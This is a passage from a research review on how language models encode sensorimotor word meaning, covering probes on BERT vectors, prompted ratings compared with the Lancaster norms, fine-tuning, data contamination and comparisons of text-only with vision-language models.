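| Stock market | 0.4 | 1.5 | −1.1 | −0.3 |

The predicted and human shifts correlate at 0.98, but the predicted shifts are only about a fifth as large, so they explain 37 percent of the variance in the human shifts. For example, the probe correctly predicts a lower smell rating for the stock market than for the flea market, but the two predicted ratings are nearly the same. Researchers should report both the correlation and the variance explained, because a high correlation alone would hide how small the predicted shifts are.

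Noise limits the score more here than it does for isolated words. If individual answers again have a standard deviation of 1, the average of ten answers has a noise variance of 0.10. On a dimension where the true shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5, the measured shifts have a reliability of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.10) = 0.71, so the correlation has a ceiling of 0.85. If the true shifts have a standard deviation of 0.2, the ceiling falls to 0.53. For taste, a few words such as "jam" and "lamb" could determine the result.

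The probe might score well because of the neighbouring words. BERT mixes information from "fish" into the vector for "market", so the probe could be using information about the smell of fish rather than anything about markets. A suitable baseline predicts each shift from the Lancaster rating of the word that differs between the sentences. Trott and Bergen used a similar baseline for relatedness, based on the profiles of words rated in isolation, such as "furry" and "wooden" in the sentences about bats. Their in-context ratings improved the prediction beyond this baseline, so people's ratings of a word in a sentence reflect more than the words around it.

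The two explanations can predict different taste ratings for "jam" in "traffic jam". If the largest change for "jam" was in taste, people rated the taste of a traffic jam at no more than 0.75. If the vector simply blended "jam" with "traffic", a linear probe would predict a value between those for the two words, perhaps half the taste rating of the food.

### How close published work has come

Nobody appears to have published this test for the Lancaster dimensions. Feng and colleagues predicted Trott and Bergen's ratings from BERT and Llama vectors, but they aimed to compare kinds of attention, not to isolate how a word's ratings change between sentences. GPT-4's ratings of the same sentences are also available, but they come from prompts rather than word vectors. The other evidence uses different ratings or has no human ratings for the sentences.

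Turton and colleagues came close in 2020 with an older set of ratings, in which people judged 387 property words, each paired with two different objects. "Abrasive" scored 4.81 for touch with "sandpaper" but 2.37 with "lava". The researchers ran each pair through the larger BERT and trained a small neural network to predict the ratings for five senses from the property word's vector. The mean R² was 0.729, but it fell to 0.607 when they replaced each property's two vectors with their average, which is the same for both objects. For taste, R² fell from 0.800 to 0.611.

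This is good evidence that the vectors carry some information about the combination, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret. The description of the ten folds doesn't mention keeping a property's two pairs in the same fold. If "abrasive lava" was in the training set and "abrasive sandpaper" in the test set, their averaged vectors were identical, and a network that had memorized 2.37 for the first would predict 2.37 for the second. Such errors would lower the score of the averaged vectors and inflate the gain. The network also trained on ratings of combinations, so it could learn directly what an object like "lava" adds.

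In 2023, Chronis and colleagues fitted maps from BERT's eighth layer to the McRae, Buchanan and Binder norms using type vectors for single words, then applied the maps to individual occurrences in sentences, as the direct test requires. They had no in-context ratings of these features, so they checked the results in other ways. One test used ten words that McRae's norms list twice, once for each meaning, such as "bat". They left these words out of the training data and predicted their properties from about 1,100 sentences. With McRae's properties, the best average precision was 0.50, where 1 would mean that all the correct properties ranked first. They don't report how well the same predictions fit the wrong meaning, so one can't tell how much of the 0.50 depends on the sentence.

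Another of their tests is closer to within-word scoring. They swapped the subject and object in 486 sentences, so that "a chambermaid stuck her head around the corner" became "a head stuck her chambermaid around the corner". When a subject moved to object position, its predicted values for Binder features such as biological motion, body and human became less pronounced. Both versions contain the same words, so the shift can't come simply from a different context word, as it could with "fish market". However, no one rated the swapped sentences, and the features that changed have more to do with being alive than with sensation.

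Mapping BERT vectors to Binder's features also lost some information about context. In the comparison with dictionary senses described earlier, the predicted features had a correlation of at most 0.30, compared with 0.41 for the original vectors.

The most similar recent study concerns concreteness, a single rating rather than a sensorimotor profile. In *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, Ghosh and Jiang (2026) used 25,000 Wikipedia sentences to train small networks to predict the concreteness ratings that nouns received in isolation from the representations in four large language models. They then tested the networks on 500 concrete nouns, each in a literal and a figurative sentence, such as a broken window and a window into a company's plans. On average, the predictions were higher than the isolated ratings for literal uses and lower for figurative ones, and the two uses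 differed as early as the second layer.

Because both sentences contain the same noun, a network that had memorized the noun's rating would predict no gap. But the vectors came from the end of a prompt asking how concrete the noun is in the sentence. They may therefore reflect the answer the model was about to give, and a probe on the noun's own vector might give a different result. Ghosh and Jiang chose the prompt because a left-to-right model's vector for the noun can't reflect the words that come after it.

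Oda and colleagues used their linear map from BERT to the Binder features to study how word meanings change over time. They applied it to occurrences of a word from the 1910s and the 2000s, then subtracted the average predicted profile for the 1910s from the one for the 2000s. "Plane" gained in motion and hearing as it came to refer more often to the aircraft than to the flat surface. "Bluegrass" gained in sound as it came to mean a kind of music. "Terrific" lost features such as harm and fear and gained pleasantness, and it had the largest increase on the positive features among 8,570 words.

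These examples are plausible, but nobody has sensorimotor ratings from readers of the 1910s to compare them with. The one numerical check used 37 words that people had scored for how much their meaning changed between two periods of text. For each word, Oda and colleagues measured the average distance between its occurrences in the two periods. The rank correlation between these distances and the human scores was 0.667 after mapping to the Binder features and 0.645 for plain BERT vectors. With only 37 words, that difference could easily be due to chance. The human scores also measure only how much a word's meaning changed, so they can't confirm that the change in "plane" involved sound.

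Another of their examples shows how the method's results can be misread. The features related to people declined for "explorer", which the researchers trace to the phrase "Internet Explorer". The map correctly detected a change in how writers used the word, but it would be wrong to infer that what people associate with explorers had changed.

A second set of human ratings appeared in *SCRIBE* in October 2026 (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026). 921 people rated 323 combinations of a concept and a Binder feature, both in isolation and in sentences written to weaken or strengthen the feature. On the 0–6 scale, the average rating was 3.23 in isolation, 2.67 in the weakening sentences and 4.23 in the strengthening ones. Kolling and colleagues prompted their models for ratings, so a probing study could still use the human ratings as an independent test. A language model wrote each sentence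 to target a particular feature, so the shifts are probably larger than in ordinary text. Individual raters agreed less about words in sentences (0.27 and 0.24) than about isolated words (0.40). Averages of eight raters had reliabilities of 0.74 and 0.72 for the two kinds of sentence.

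## Comparing embeddings with the ratings a model gives when asked

A researcher can ask a language model directly how strongly people experience a lemon through taste, instead of training a probe. The researcher gives the model roughly the same instructions that human raters received, then correlates its answers with the norms. This method doesn't require access to the model's vectors, which OpenAI and Google keep private for their commercial models.

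### Why the two methods can disagree

A probe is trained on human ratings to predict a word's rating from the vector at one point in the network. A prompted rating is the output of the whole network, and the model is usually given no human ratings first, so it has to infer from the instructions what the question means and how to use the scale. For example, English-speaking raters score "daydream" high on head action. A probe can learn that convention from its training words, but a model given only the question might interpret head action as nodding.

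Ratings can therefore be poor even when the vectors contain the information. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, found that GPT-3.5 rated touch at 3.97 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.21 from people, and that its touch ratings correlated at −0.10 with the human ones. GPT-3.5 probably had some information about what people touch, since even Chen and colleagues' static embeddings predicted touch ratings better than chance. It seems more likely that the model misinterpreted the question or the scale than that it lacked the information.

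Ratings can also be accurate when a probe fails to recover the same information from an embedding. A model can reach its answer in several steps, such as going from the name of a dish to its ingredients and then to their taste. The vector for the name may not contain the result in a form that a linear probe can recover. In a left-to-right model, the vector for "lemon" in "The lemon needed a new gearbox" can't reflect the word "gearbox" because it comes later, but a rating given after the whole sentence can. The model may also have memorized the published norms.

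### Emotion, sensation and movement

Xu and colleagues collected ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, all models from 2023. For the eleven sensorimotor dimensions, they used the 4,442 words that appear in both the Lancaster norms and the Glasgow norms, a set of ratings from 829 people. They also took seven dimensions that they class as non-sensorimotor from the Glasgow norms: valence (how good or bad something is), arousal, dominance, size, gender, concreteness and imageability.

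The models' first responses were objections that they have no body, so the researchers changed "do you experience" to "do human beings experience". They ran each model four times and averaged its answers.

Pairing each non-sensorimotor dimension with each sensorimotor one gives 77 pairs. Model ratings agreed more closely with human ratings on the non-sensorimotor dimension in 65 of these pairs for GPT-4, 67 for GPT-3.5, 76 for PaLM and all 77 for Gemini. The pattern is clear, but the paper's title, which says that models without grounding don't recover sensorimotor features, is too strong for GPT-4. GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hand and arm, compared with 0.64 for arousal and 0.63 for dominance.

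Xu and colleagues also compared the models with individual raters. For each dimension, they correlated every run of a model with every person who had rated enough of the same words, and tested whether these correlations were lower than the correlations between pairs of people. The table gives the number of cases in which they found no evidence that the model's correlations were lower.

| Domain | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
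|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4 was the only model to succeed in any sensory or motor domain. On touch, vision and hand action, its ratings were closer to one person's ratings than another person's were.

A model can fairly easily agree with individual raters as well as they agree with one another, because two people's ratings both contain noise, while a model's answers contain little. If individual raters correlate with one another at 0.33, the attenuation formula implies that a model with noiseless answers would match that figure by correlating with the raters' shared opinion at only 0.33/√0.33 = 0.57. Failing this test is therefore more informative than passing it. Xu and colleagues had 22,730 pairs of people for each Glasgow dimension but only 105 for each sense and 196 for each body part, so their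 tests could detect much smaller shortfalls on the Glasgow dimensions. The models still did best on those dimensions, so sample sizes don't explain the pattern.

The decline measured with RSA, which compares distances between words over a whole domain, differed between model families. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, agreement was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower in the sensory domain than in the non-sensorimotor one, but 0.20 to 0.22 lower in the motor domain. For PaLM and Gemini, it was more than 0.2 lower in both the sensory and motor domains, which did not differ significantly. The lower motor agreement may be partly due to the raters, who agreed less about action than about perception in Trott and Bergen's data.

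Xu and colleagues also checked whether concreteness could explain the results. They recalculated each correlation between model and human ratings while controlling for concreteness, and the new correlations closely followed the original ones across dimensions and models (0.93). The ranking of the dimensions therefore hardly changed. This figure alone does not rule out an overall drop, since lowering every correlation by 0.2 would leave the ranking intact. They also sorted the words by concreteness into groups of 100 and found no overall effect of concreteness on agreement, although there were signs of higher agreement for concrete words in the sensory domain.

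One of their validation results complicates the conclusion about movement. When GPT-4 rated how easily people can grasp the objects in Amsel and colleagues' norms, its ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.88, compared with 0.66 for hand and arm action in the Lancaster norms. The Amsel words are all concrete nouns, which may make them easier to rate. Graspability is also more specific than "performing an action with the hand", so the vagueness of the Lancaster question may partly explain the lower correlation.

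### Whether image training explains GPT-4's lead

According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text. If images helped, the gains should be largest on the most visual dimensions. Xu and colleagues measured how visual each of the 18 dimensions is by the strength of the correlation between its human ratings and those for vision, which is 0.69 for imageability and 0.01 for taste. They measured the gain as the difference between the two models' correlations with people, after the transformation

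z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

This stretches the scale near 1, where improvement is harder. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, agreement rose from 0.90 to 0.93 for valence and from 0.71 to 0.93 for concreteness, gains of 0.19 and 0.77 on the stretched scale. The degree to which a dimension is visual accounted for 70 percent of the variance in the gains from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and 26 percent in those from PaLM to Gemini.

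These figures are suggestive, but they rest on only two pairs of models, and the models in each pair differ in much besides images, including their text data and later training. Model size alone can produce large gains on sensory ratings. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) found that agreement on sensory dimensions rose from −0.16 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters to 0.73 with 70 billion, and neither model takes images. The regression also includes vision itself, which correlates perfectly with vision, so that point strongly influences the fitted line.

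Two other studies cast doubt on this explanation. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) had GPT models judge how similar pairs of stimuli are, and found that training GPT-4 on images didn't necessarily bring improvements specific to vision. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which also handles audio and video. GPT-4o's vision ratings agreed much less with people's (0.44) than GPT-4's did (0.69). The two models may also differ in other ways, so a fair test needs pairs of models that differ only in whether they were trained on images.

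### Agreement sense by sense

Lee and colleagues had four GPT models rate 3,611 Lancaster words on the six senses, ten times each. They removed words that many raters didn't know and kept only one word per stem. For comparison, they repeatedly split the human raters of each word into two groups of ten and correlated the groups' average ratings.

| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Two groups of people |
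|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Touch | −0.10 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Interoception | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Vision | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Smell | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Taste | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

GPT-4 matches the human figure for taste, smell and vision, but its ratings could still improve. The human figure is the correlation between two noisy averages of ten people each, while the models' figures are correlations with the average of all the raters. For taste, if two groups of ten correlate at 0.47, the average of all twenty has a reliability of about 2 × 0.47/(1 + 0.47) = 0.64, so a perfect model could be expected to reach a correlation of √0.64 = 0.80.

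The human figure for taste is also far below the reliability of 0.96 that Lynott and colleagues report, probably because the human figure is a rank correlation and most words have taste ratings near zero.

In a stricter test, Lee and colleagues compared whole profiles. They counted a model's profile for a word as inaccurate if its distance from the human average exceeded 95 percent of the distances between random groups of raters. By this standard, 83 percent of GPT-4's profiles were accurate, compared with 74 percent for GPT-4o and 23 percent for GPT-3.5.

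The researchers also examined 315 words on which both larger models differed clearly from people. Most errors were ratings that were too high. The models rated "clothier" high for touch and "nostril" high for smell, apparently because clothiers handle fabric and nostrils are for smelling. They rated "toughly" high for touch, as if it were "tough", while people rated it low on every sense. These errors suggest that the models relied on related words, which is also a risk with probes. Some differences are harder to count as errors. People rated "vineyard" high only for vision, but the models' high smell rating is also reasonable.

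Hollander (2025) also used the Lancaster instructions in *Evaluating sensorimotor knowledge in large language models* and concluded that language models struggle with the task. The study is a one-paragraph conference abstract without figures, so it adds little to the larger comparisons.

### Ratings of words in sentences

Asking a model for ratings suits ambiguous words because the prompt can include a whole sentence. Trott had GPT-4 rate the words in Trott and Bergen's 448 sentences, with a separate prompt for each sentence and dimension. Trott and Bergen report that its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.45 to 0.75 across dimensions, and that agreement was higher for perception than for action. On some dimensions, GPT-4's ratings were closer to the human average than individual people's were.

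These correlations combine differences between words with differences between uses of the same word, so they are weak evidence that GPT-4's ratings depended on the sentence. Trott and Bergen found better evidence when they repeated an analysis with GPT-4's ratings in place of the human ones. As with the human ratings, the distance between two uses of a word was larger when the uses had different meanings, and this effect was larger for unrelated meanings than for related ones.

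Some dimensions were more strongly correlated in GPT-4's ratings than in human ratings. For example, the correlation between head action and hand action was 0.36 higher. GPT-4's ratings work well for comparing meanings, but they would mislead a researcher studying how the dimensions relate to each other.

### Whether fine-tuning reveals knowledge or teaches it

If a model's main problem is understanding the question, a few thousand examples should help. Wu, Conde and colleagues tested this in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini, which means training it further. They trained one version on human ratings in English, another on human ratings in Dutch that covered only the senses, and a third on questions and answers. They then used RSA to compare the distances between the models' ratings with the distances between the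 human ratings.

| Version of GPT-4o-mini | English words, all dimensions | Dutch words, senses only |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.192 | 0.125 |
| Trained on English ratings | 0.724 | 0.641 |
| Trained on Dutch ratings | 0.577 | 0.721 |

The model's improvement after fine-tuning is weak evidence that it went from knowing little to knowing a great deal, because its initial score depended heavily on the procedure. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's vision ratings correlated with human ratings at −0.08 in this study but at 0.33 in Lee and colleagues'. The two studies used different word lists and prompts, and a model's knowledge of what people see can hardly change that much with the prompt.

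Fine-tuning, like training a probe, could either reveal knowledge the model already has or add it. If the model never trained on the rating for "lemon", any information it has about lemons in particular must come from its earlier training. It can learn from the examples how people use the taste scale, then apply that scale to the information it already has. A high score on new words is therefore evidence of prior knowledge, as it is for a probe. But a linear probe can only reweight the numbers in a vector, while fine-tuning changes the network, so the model may learn to compute something it didn't compute before. It could also learn a rule such as "give foods a 4 for taste", which would only require it to encode that a lemon is a food.

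The transfer results give some support to the idea that fine-tuning reveals knowledge the model already has. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings improved the English scores. Although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses, RSA agreement on English motor dimensions rose from 0.105 to 0.345. Part of this gain could come from overlap between dimensions, since tasting something also involves the mouth.

The version trained on questions and answers improved much less. Its touch correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.53, compared with 0.83 for the version trained on English ratings, and on five of the eleven dimensions it did no better than the original model. A broad new understanding of sensation would likely have carried over more to a different format, so much of what the other versions learned was probably how to give ratings.

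Wu and colleagues instead suggest that fine-tuning reorganized the model's representations. They interpret as a sign of this the near-zero correlation (−0.05) between how accurately the original model and the English-trained version rated each word. But they compared ratings, not internal vectors. If the original model was misusing the scale, its accuracy on a given word would have been partly due to chance, and learning the scale would change which words it rated most accurately without reorganizing its representations.

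An open model would allow a more direct test. A researcher could train a probe on the original model's vectors and fine-tune a copy of the model on the same words, then compare the two on new words. If the probe did as well as the fine-tuned model, the information was already readable in the vectors. If the fine-tuned model did much better, either the original model held the information in a form the probe couldn't read, or fine-tuning had taught the network to compute something new. A learning curve would help distinguish these explanations, because if 50 examples are enough, fine-tuning has probably taught the model little more than how to answer.

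### Rating a property and mentioning it unprompted

A rating question names the property, so a good answer doesn't show that the model would mention the property when describing a thing freely. In May 2026, Chlapanis and colleagues compared rating with free description in 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They focused mainly on abstract words such as "justice".

In the first experiment, each model listed four associations for each of 293 abstract nouns, and another language model sorted these into four categories: sensorimotor, internal state and emotion, social, and verbal association. The researchers calculated what share of each word's associations fell into each category, for the model and for people. They then correlated the model's shares with people's across all the words, separately for each category, and averaged the four correlations. The best model's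 average was 0.38, compared with an estimated human ceiling of 0.97. In a second experiment, with a different set of categories and 235 abstract words, the best model reached 0.37 and the ceiling was 0.92.

Sensorimotor associations weren't rare in the models' answers. The models differed more from people in emotion and internal states, which made up 32.5 percent of people's associations but only 13.5 percent of GPT-5.4's and 7.6 percent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The models gave many more verbal associations than people did.

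Some of the gap in the first experiment may come from its design. People responded to German nouns while the models received English translations, and the ceiling doesn't account for this difference in language. The ceiling also looks too high, since it was based on 10 people per word, while the second experiment had about 30 and a lower ceiling. But the second experiment was in English and gave nearly the same result for the models, so these problems can't explain most of the gap.

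Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. Their results for 119 concrete words only partly support this. Agreement was higher, between 0.36 and 0.53, but still well below the human ceiling, which was again 0.92.

The same models did much better when they rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions. The best average was 0.76, with a human ceiling of 0.87. The next table compares the two tasks for some of the models, and its motor column covers only the self-motion dimension.

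| Model | Free associations | Sensory ratings | Motor ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | −0.09 | 0.49 |

The sensory column shows how much models have improved since Xu and colleagues' study. The three commercial models gave sensory ratings close to people's, and newer models have come out since May 2026. Motor ratings still matched people's poorly, as in Xu and colleagues' study. However, Gemma 3 12B, a small model, did far better on self-motion than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The larger model is unlikely to know less about movement, so it may have interpreted "self-motion" differently from the human raters.

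Free association also depends on how developers train a model to behave. The Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.45 in the first experiment before instruction tuning, the training that turns a language model into an assistant. This was higher than any finished model's score. After instruction tuning, it scored 0.36 with the same prompt. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.27 to 0.34 when it was asked for the first things an ordinary person would think of.

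In *The Zero Body Problem*, Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) found a similar split in fiction. They used the Lancaster norms and concreteness ratings to score the sensory language in stories by people and by 19 models, all responding to the same 1,000 prompts. Every model differed significantly from people on at least ten of the twelve scales, though most differences were small. Gemini models generally used more sensory language than people, while Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen models used less. Linear probes on five models could detect sensory language in human stories for at least several scales, so a failure to represent sensory language doesn't fully explain why some models use less of it.

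Hicke and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning is the cause here too. In a public dataset of preferred and rejected answers that developers use for such training, the rejected answers contained more visual and tactile language than the preferred ones. This evidence is preliminary because the dataset shows what such training could discourage, but not what caused any particular model's style.

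### Features inside the model

Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside two of their models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a model's vector x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is that feature's strength in the current vector. Training pushes most f values to zero, so each feature tends to respond to something recognizable. Unlike a probe, the autoencoder learns its features without human ratings.

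The researchers first found features that responded in sentences leading up to nouns from a particular category, such as sensorimotor nouns. They then measured how strongly each feature responded to the 751 rated nouns and, for each dimension, chose the feature that best matched the human ratings. For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with the ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. Picking the best of many features inflates this result only slightly, because the best of 10,000 unrelated features would reach a correlation of about 0.14 by chance over 751 words.

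For some dimensions, the best feature matched the human ratings better than the model's answers did. Gemma 3 4B is an especially clear case, because it had features that followed sensory dimensions, yet its sensory ratings had a correlation of −0.09 with people's. The model didn't use the sensory information in its vectors to answer the rating question.

Chlapanis and colleagues caution that the features aren't purely sensory. One of the best sensory features, with a correlation of 0.58, responds to edible foods, so it has the same confound with category as a taste probe. They also fixed individual features at a high value while Gemma 3 4B listed associations, and fixing the sensory feature raised the share of sensorimotor associations by 5.3 percentage points. This shows that strengthening a feature can affect what the model writes. Testing whether the model normally depends on the feature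 would require removing it.

### Whether the models have already seen the norms

Anyone can download the Lancaster norms, so a model's web training data may include the ratings it is supposed to predict. This problem, called data contamination, affects prompted ratings most, because a model could reproduce memorized ratings. It can also affect probes on recent models, but not on BERT, which is older than the norms.

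The results so far don't look like wholesale copying of the Lancaster ratings, which would produce a perfect correlation. GPT-4's correlations were only 0.47 to 0.71 in Lee and colleagues' study, and GPT-4o-mini's vision ratings were useless in Wu and colleagues'. Partial memorization is harder to rule out, since a model might have memorized the ratings of a few hundred words or learned from text about the norms which words are typical of each sense. Fine-tuning could also make this information easier to retrieve, which would make an increase like the one from 0.192 to 0.724 harder to interpret.

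A model is less likely to have memorized ratings published after its training data end. Trott and Bergen released the preprint on their sentence ratings in March 2022, and GPT-4's training data mostly end in September 2021, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have memorized them. Models with later training data may have, so researchers could test those models on ratings published after their release. For models released before October 2026, Kolling and colleagues' ratings from that month would qualify.

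Collecting new ratings for words that already have published ones is a more sensitive test of memorization. The published average for a word reflects the raters' shared opinion plus random error, and a new group of the same size would have the same opinion but a different error. A model that only knows what people generally think should agree equally well with both sets of averages. If it agrees better with the published set, even though both groups are equally reliable and answered the same questions, it has probably memorized some of the published numbers, including their errors.

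## Comparing text-only with multimodal models

If text lacks some of the perceptual information that contributes to word meaning, a model trained on both images and text should encode more sensorimotor information than one trained on text alone. The gain should be largest for vision and smaller for taste or smell, which photographs convey only indirectly. If Louwerse is right that language already encodes much of what speakers perceive, images should add little.

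The test needs two models that differ only in whether they were trained on images, and such pairs are rare. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in many other ways, so GPT-4's better ratings were only weak evidence that training on images had an effect.

### What has to match

Developers build many vision-language models by attaching an image encoder to a finished text-only model and continuing training. That text-only model is the natural baseline, but it can be unclear which version to use. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct builds on Qwen2-7B but was also trained to follow instructions. On one test described below, it scores 0.3 points lower than Qwen2-7B, but 3.2 points lower than Qwen2-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions using text alone.

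The text-only and multimodal models also have to be trained on matching text. Multimodal models usually learn from images paired with captions, which are short, concrete descriptions of visible things. A model could learn more about everyday objects from the captions alone. As it adapts to the captions, it may also lose some of what it had learned about words that captions rarely contain, such as "headache" or "justice".

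Model size affects the comparison because larger models often do better on sensory ratings even without images. The training objective also affects it because it changes how the vectors are arranged. BERT learns to fill in missing words, and "black" and "white" fit many of the same gaps. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns to give a picture and its caption similar vectors and to separate that caption from the captions of other pictures. This training favors different vectors for "a black dog" and "a white dog".

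The best design uses three models: the original, a twin that continues training on captions alone, and a twin that trains on the same captions with their pictures. The total change then splits into two parts:

score(captions and images) − score(original) = [score(captions and images) − score(captions only)] + [score(captions only) − score(original)]

The first bracketed term is the effect of the images, and the second is the effect of the text. A fourth twin model, trained with the images shuffled among the captions, would show whether a gain depends on each image matching its caption.

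### Reporting bias and the colour of bananas

People tend not to mention what everyone already knows. This reporting bias is the main reason to expect images to help. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, found that "green banana" is more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitized books. A model that learned the colours of fruit by counting word pairs would therefore wrongly conclude that bananas are usually green.

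Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often 521 common objects appear in each of eleven colours, and converted the answers into percentages. Lemons, for example, came out as 73 percent yellow. They sorted the objects into 198 with one typical colour, such as carrots, 208 with a few, such as apples, and 115 that can have almost any colour, such as cars. In the digitized books, a colour word came before 5.6 percent of mentions of objects with one typical colour, compared with 20.3 percent for those that can have almost any colour.

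The researchers then had GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT complete sentences such as "Most bananas are ___". The average of two rank correlations was 0.63 between the models' answers and the colour frequencies in the books, but only 0.40 to 0.43 between the models' answers and people's judgements. This is good evidence that the models had picked up the bias in the text. Paik and colleagues also conclude that the bias affects single-colour objects most, but the evidence for that is weak. The correlation with people's judgements was 0.40 for single-colour objects and 0.43 for objects of any colour, a difference of only about one standard error given how much individual objects varied.

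CLIP can't fill in blanks, so to include it in the comparison, the researchers trained small networks to predict the colour percentages from each model's vectors. After training on 311 objects, the average correlation between predicted and actual percentages for unseen objects was 0.64 for CLIP, 0.55 for RoBERTa and 0.54 for GPT-2. CLIP also had a much shorter description length (27, against 42 for RoBERTa and 45 for GPT-2), which means the colours were easier to extract from its vectors.

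CLIP was trained on different text and with a different objective from the other models, so we can't be certain that the images explain its lead. The captions probably don't explain it, because Paik and colleagues cite evidence that reporting bias is even stronger in the text of many image datasets. The training objective could still have contributed.

A model can also encode how colours relate to each other without encoding which objects have them. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* cites Abdou and colleagues (2021) as finding that text-only models arrange colour words in a way that matches human colour perception. A model could therefore place "orange" between "red" and "yellow" but still encode bananas as green.

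### The twins of 2021

In *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?*, Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2021) trained text-only versions of two vision-language models, VideoBERT and VisualBERT. VideoBERT learned from about 300,000 cooking videos and their transcribed speech, and VisualBERT from photographs with five captions each. Each text-only version had the same architecture as its multimodal counterpart and received the same text, without the videos or photographs. Both versions of VideoBERT started from scratch, and both versions of VisualBERT started from BERT.

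The table gives three of their tests. The first is to choose which of two ways of doing a physical task would work, such as using steel wool or a cotton ball to remove gloss from furniture, so guessing scores 50. The second is to identify who does what to whom in a sentence. The third measures how well a noun's vectors group by the adjective before it, for example whether those for sharp knives are separate from those for dull ones. Perfect grouping would score 100.

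| Model and test | Original BERT | Text-only twin | Twin with images | Effect of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoBERT, physical tasks | 55.4 | 57.9 | 58.5 | +0.6 |
| VideoBERT, who does what | 90.1 | 84.3 | 84.7 | +0.4 |
| VideoBERT, adjective groups | 51.3 | 69.3 | 67.0 | −2.3 |
| VisualBERT, physical tasks | 55.4 | 54.8 | 55.8 | +1.0 |
| VisualBERT, who does what | 90.1 | 89.0 | 89.6 | +0.6 |
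| VisualBERT, adjective groups | 51.3 | 53.7 | 55.8 | +2.1 |

Without the text-only twins, the results would have been misleading. VideoBERT scored 5.4 points lower than BERT on the second test, which would have suggested that the videos hurt performance, but it scored slightly higher than its twin. On the third test, VideoBERT scored 15.7 points higher than BERT, which would have suggested that the videos helped, but its twin did even better.

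The largest gain from images was 3.0 points, for VisualBERT on physical tasks when the researchers also retrained its last layer. Yun and colleagues conclude that the margins are too small to show a general benefit. They also trained probes to identify the adjective from the noun's vector, but every model scored between 96.8 and 99.3 percent, which left little room for images to help. None of their tests used sensorimotor ratings, and a few hundred thousand cooking videos cover a narrow range of situations, so the study is weaker evidence about sensory knowledge than about how to make the comparison.

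Pezzelle, Takmaz and Fernández reported a more favourable result in the same year, when they compared vision-language models with BERT on human judgements of word similarity. *Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2026), which Pezzelle co-wrote, says that the vision-language models matched people better, but only on pairs of concrete words. Images should help with these words, but so should captions, which are mostly about concrete things. A comparison with the original BERT can't separate the two effects.

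*Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) also concludes that models of this generation didn't generally outperform BERT. It names one real competitor, Vokenization, which supplements ordinary language training by having the model predict a picture that goes with each word.

### Telling synonyms from antonyms

In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built two tests of sensory knowledge and ran them on 30 models. The first, SensoryVec, consists of 349 triples of an adjective, a synonym and an antonym, such as "small", "little" and "big". The researchers put each word of a triple into the same three sentences and average its last-layer vectors. A model gets the triple right if the adjective's vector has a higher cosine similarity to the synonym's than to the antonym's, so guessing scores 50 percent.

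BERT had the best overall score, 72.21 percent, compared with 64.18 percent for VisualBERT. CLIP scored 71.06 percent overall but did better than BERT on visual words, with 75.37 percent to BERT's 70.44. Working back from the percentages gives 203 visual and 146 non-visual triples. The next table shows how scores changed from each text-only model to the vision-language model built on it.

| From text-only to vision-language | All triples | Visual | Non-visual |
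|---|---|---|---|
| BERT to VisualBERT | −8.0 | −4.9 | −12.3 |
| Qwen-7B to Qwen-VL-Chat | +0.3 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Mistral-7B to LLaVA-1.6 | −0.3 | +1.5 | −2.7 |
| Vicuna-7B to LLaVA-1.6 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.7 |

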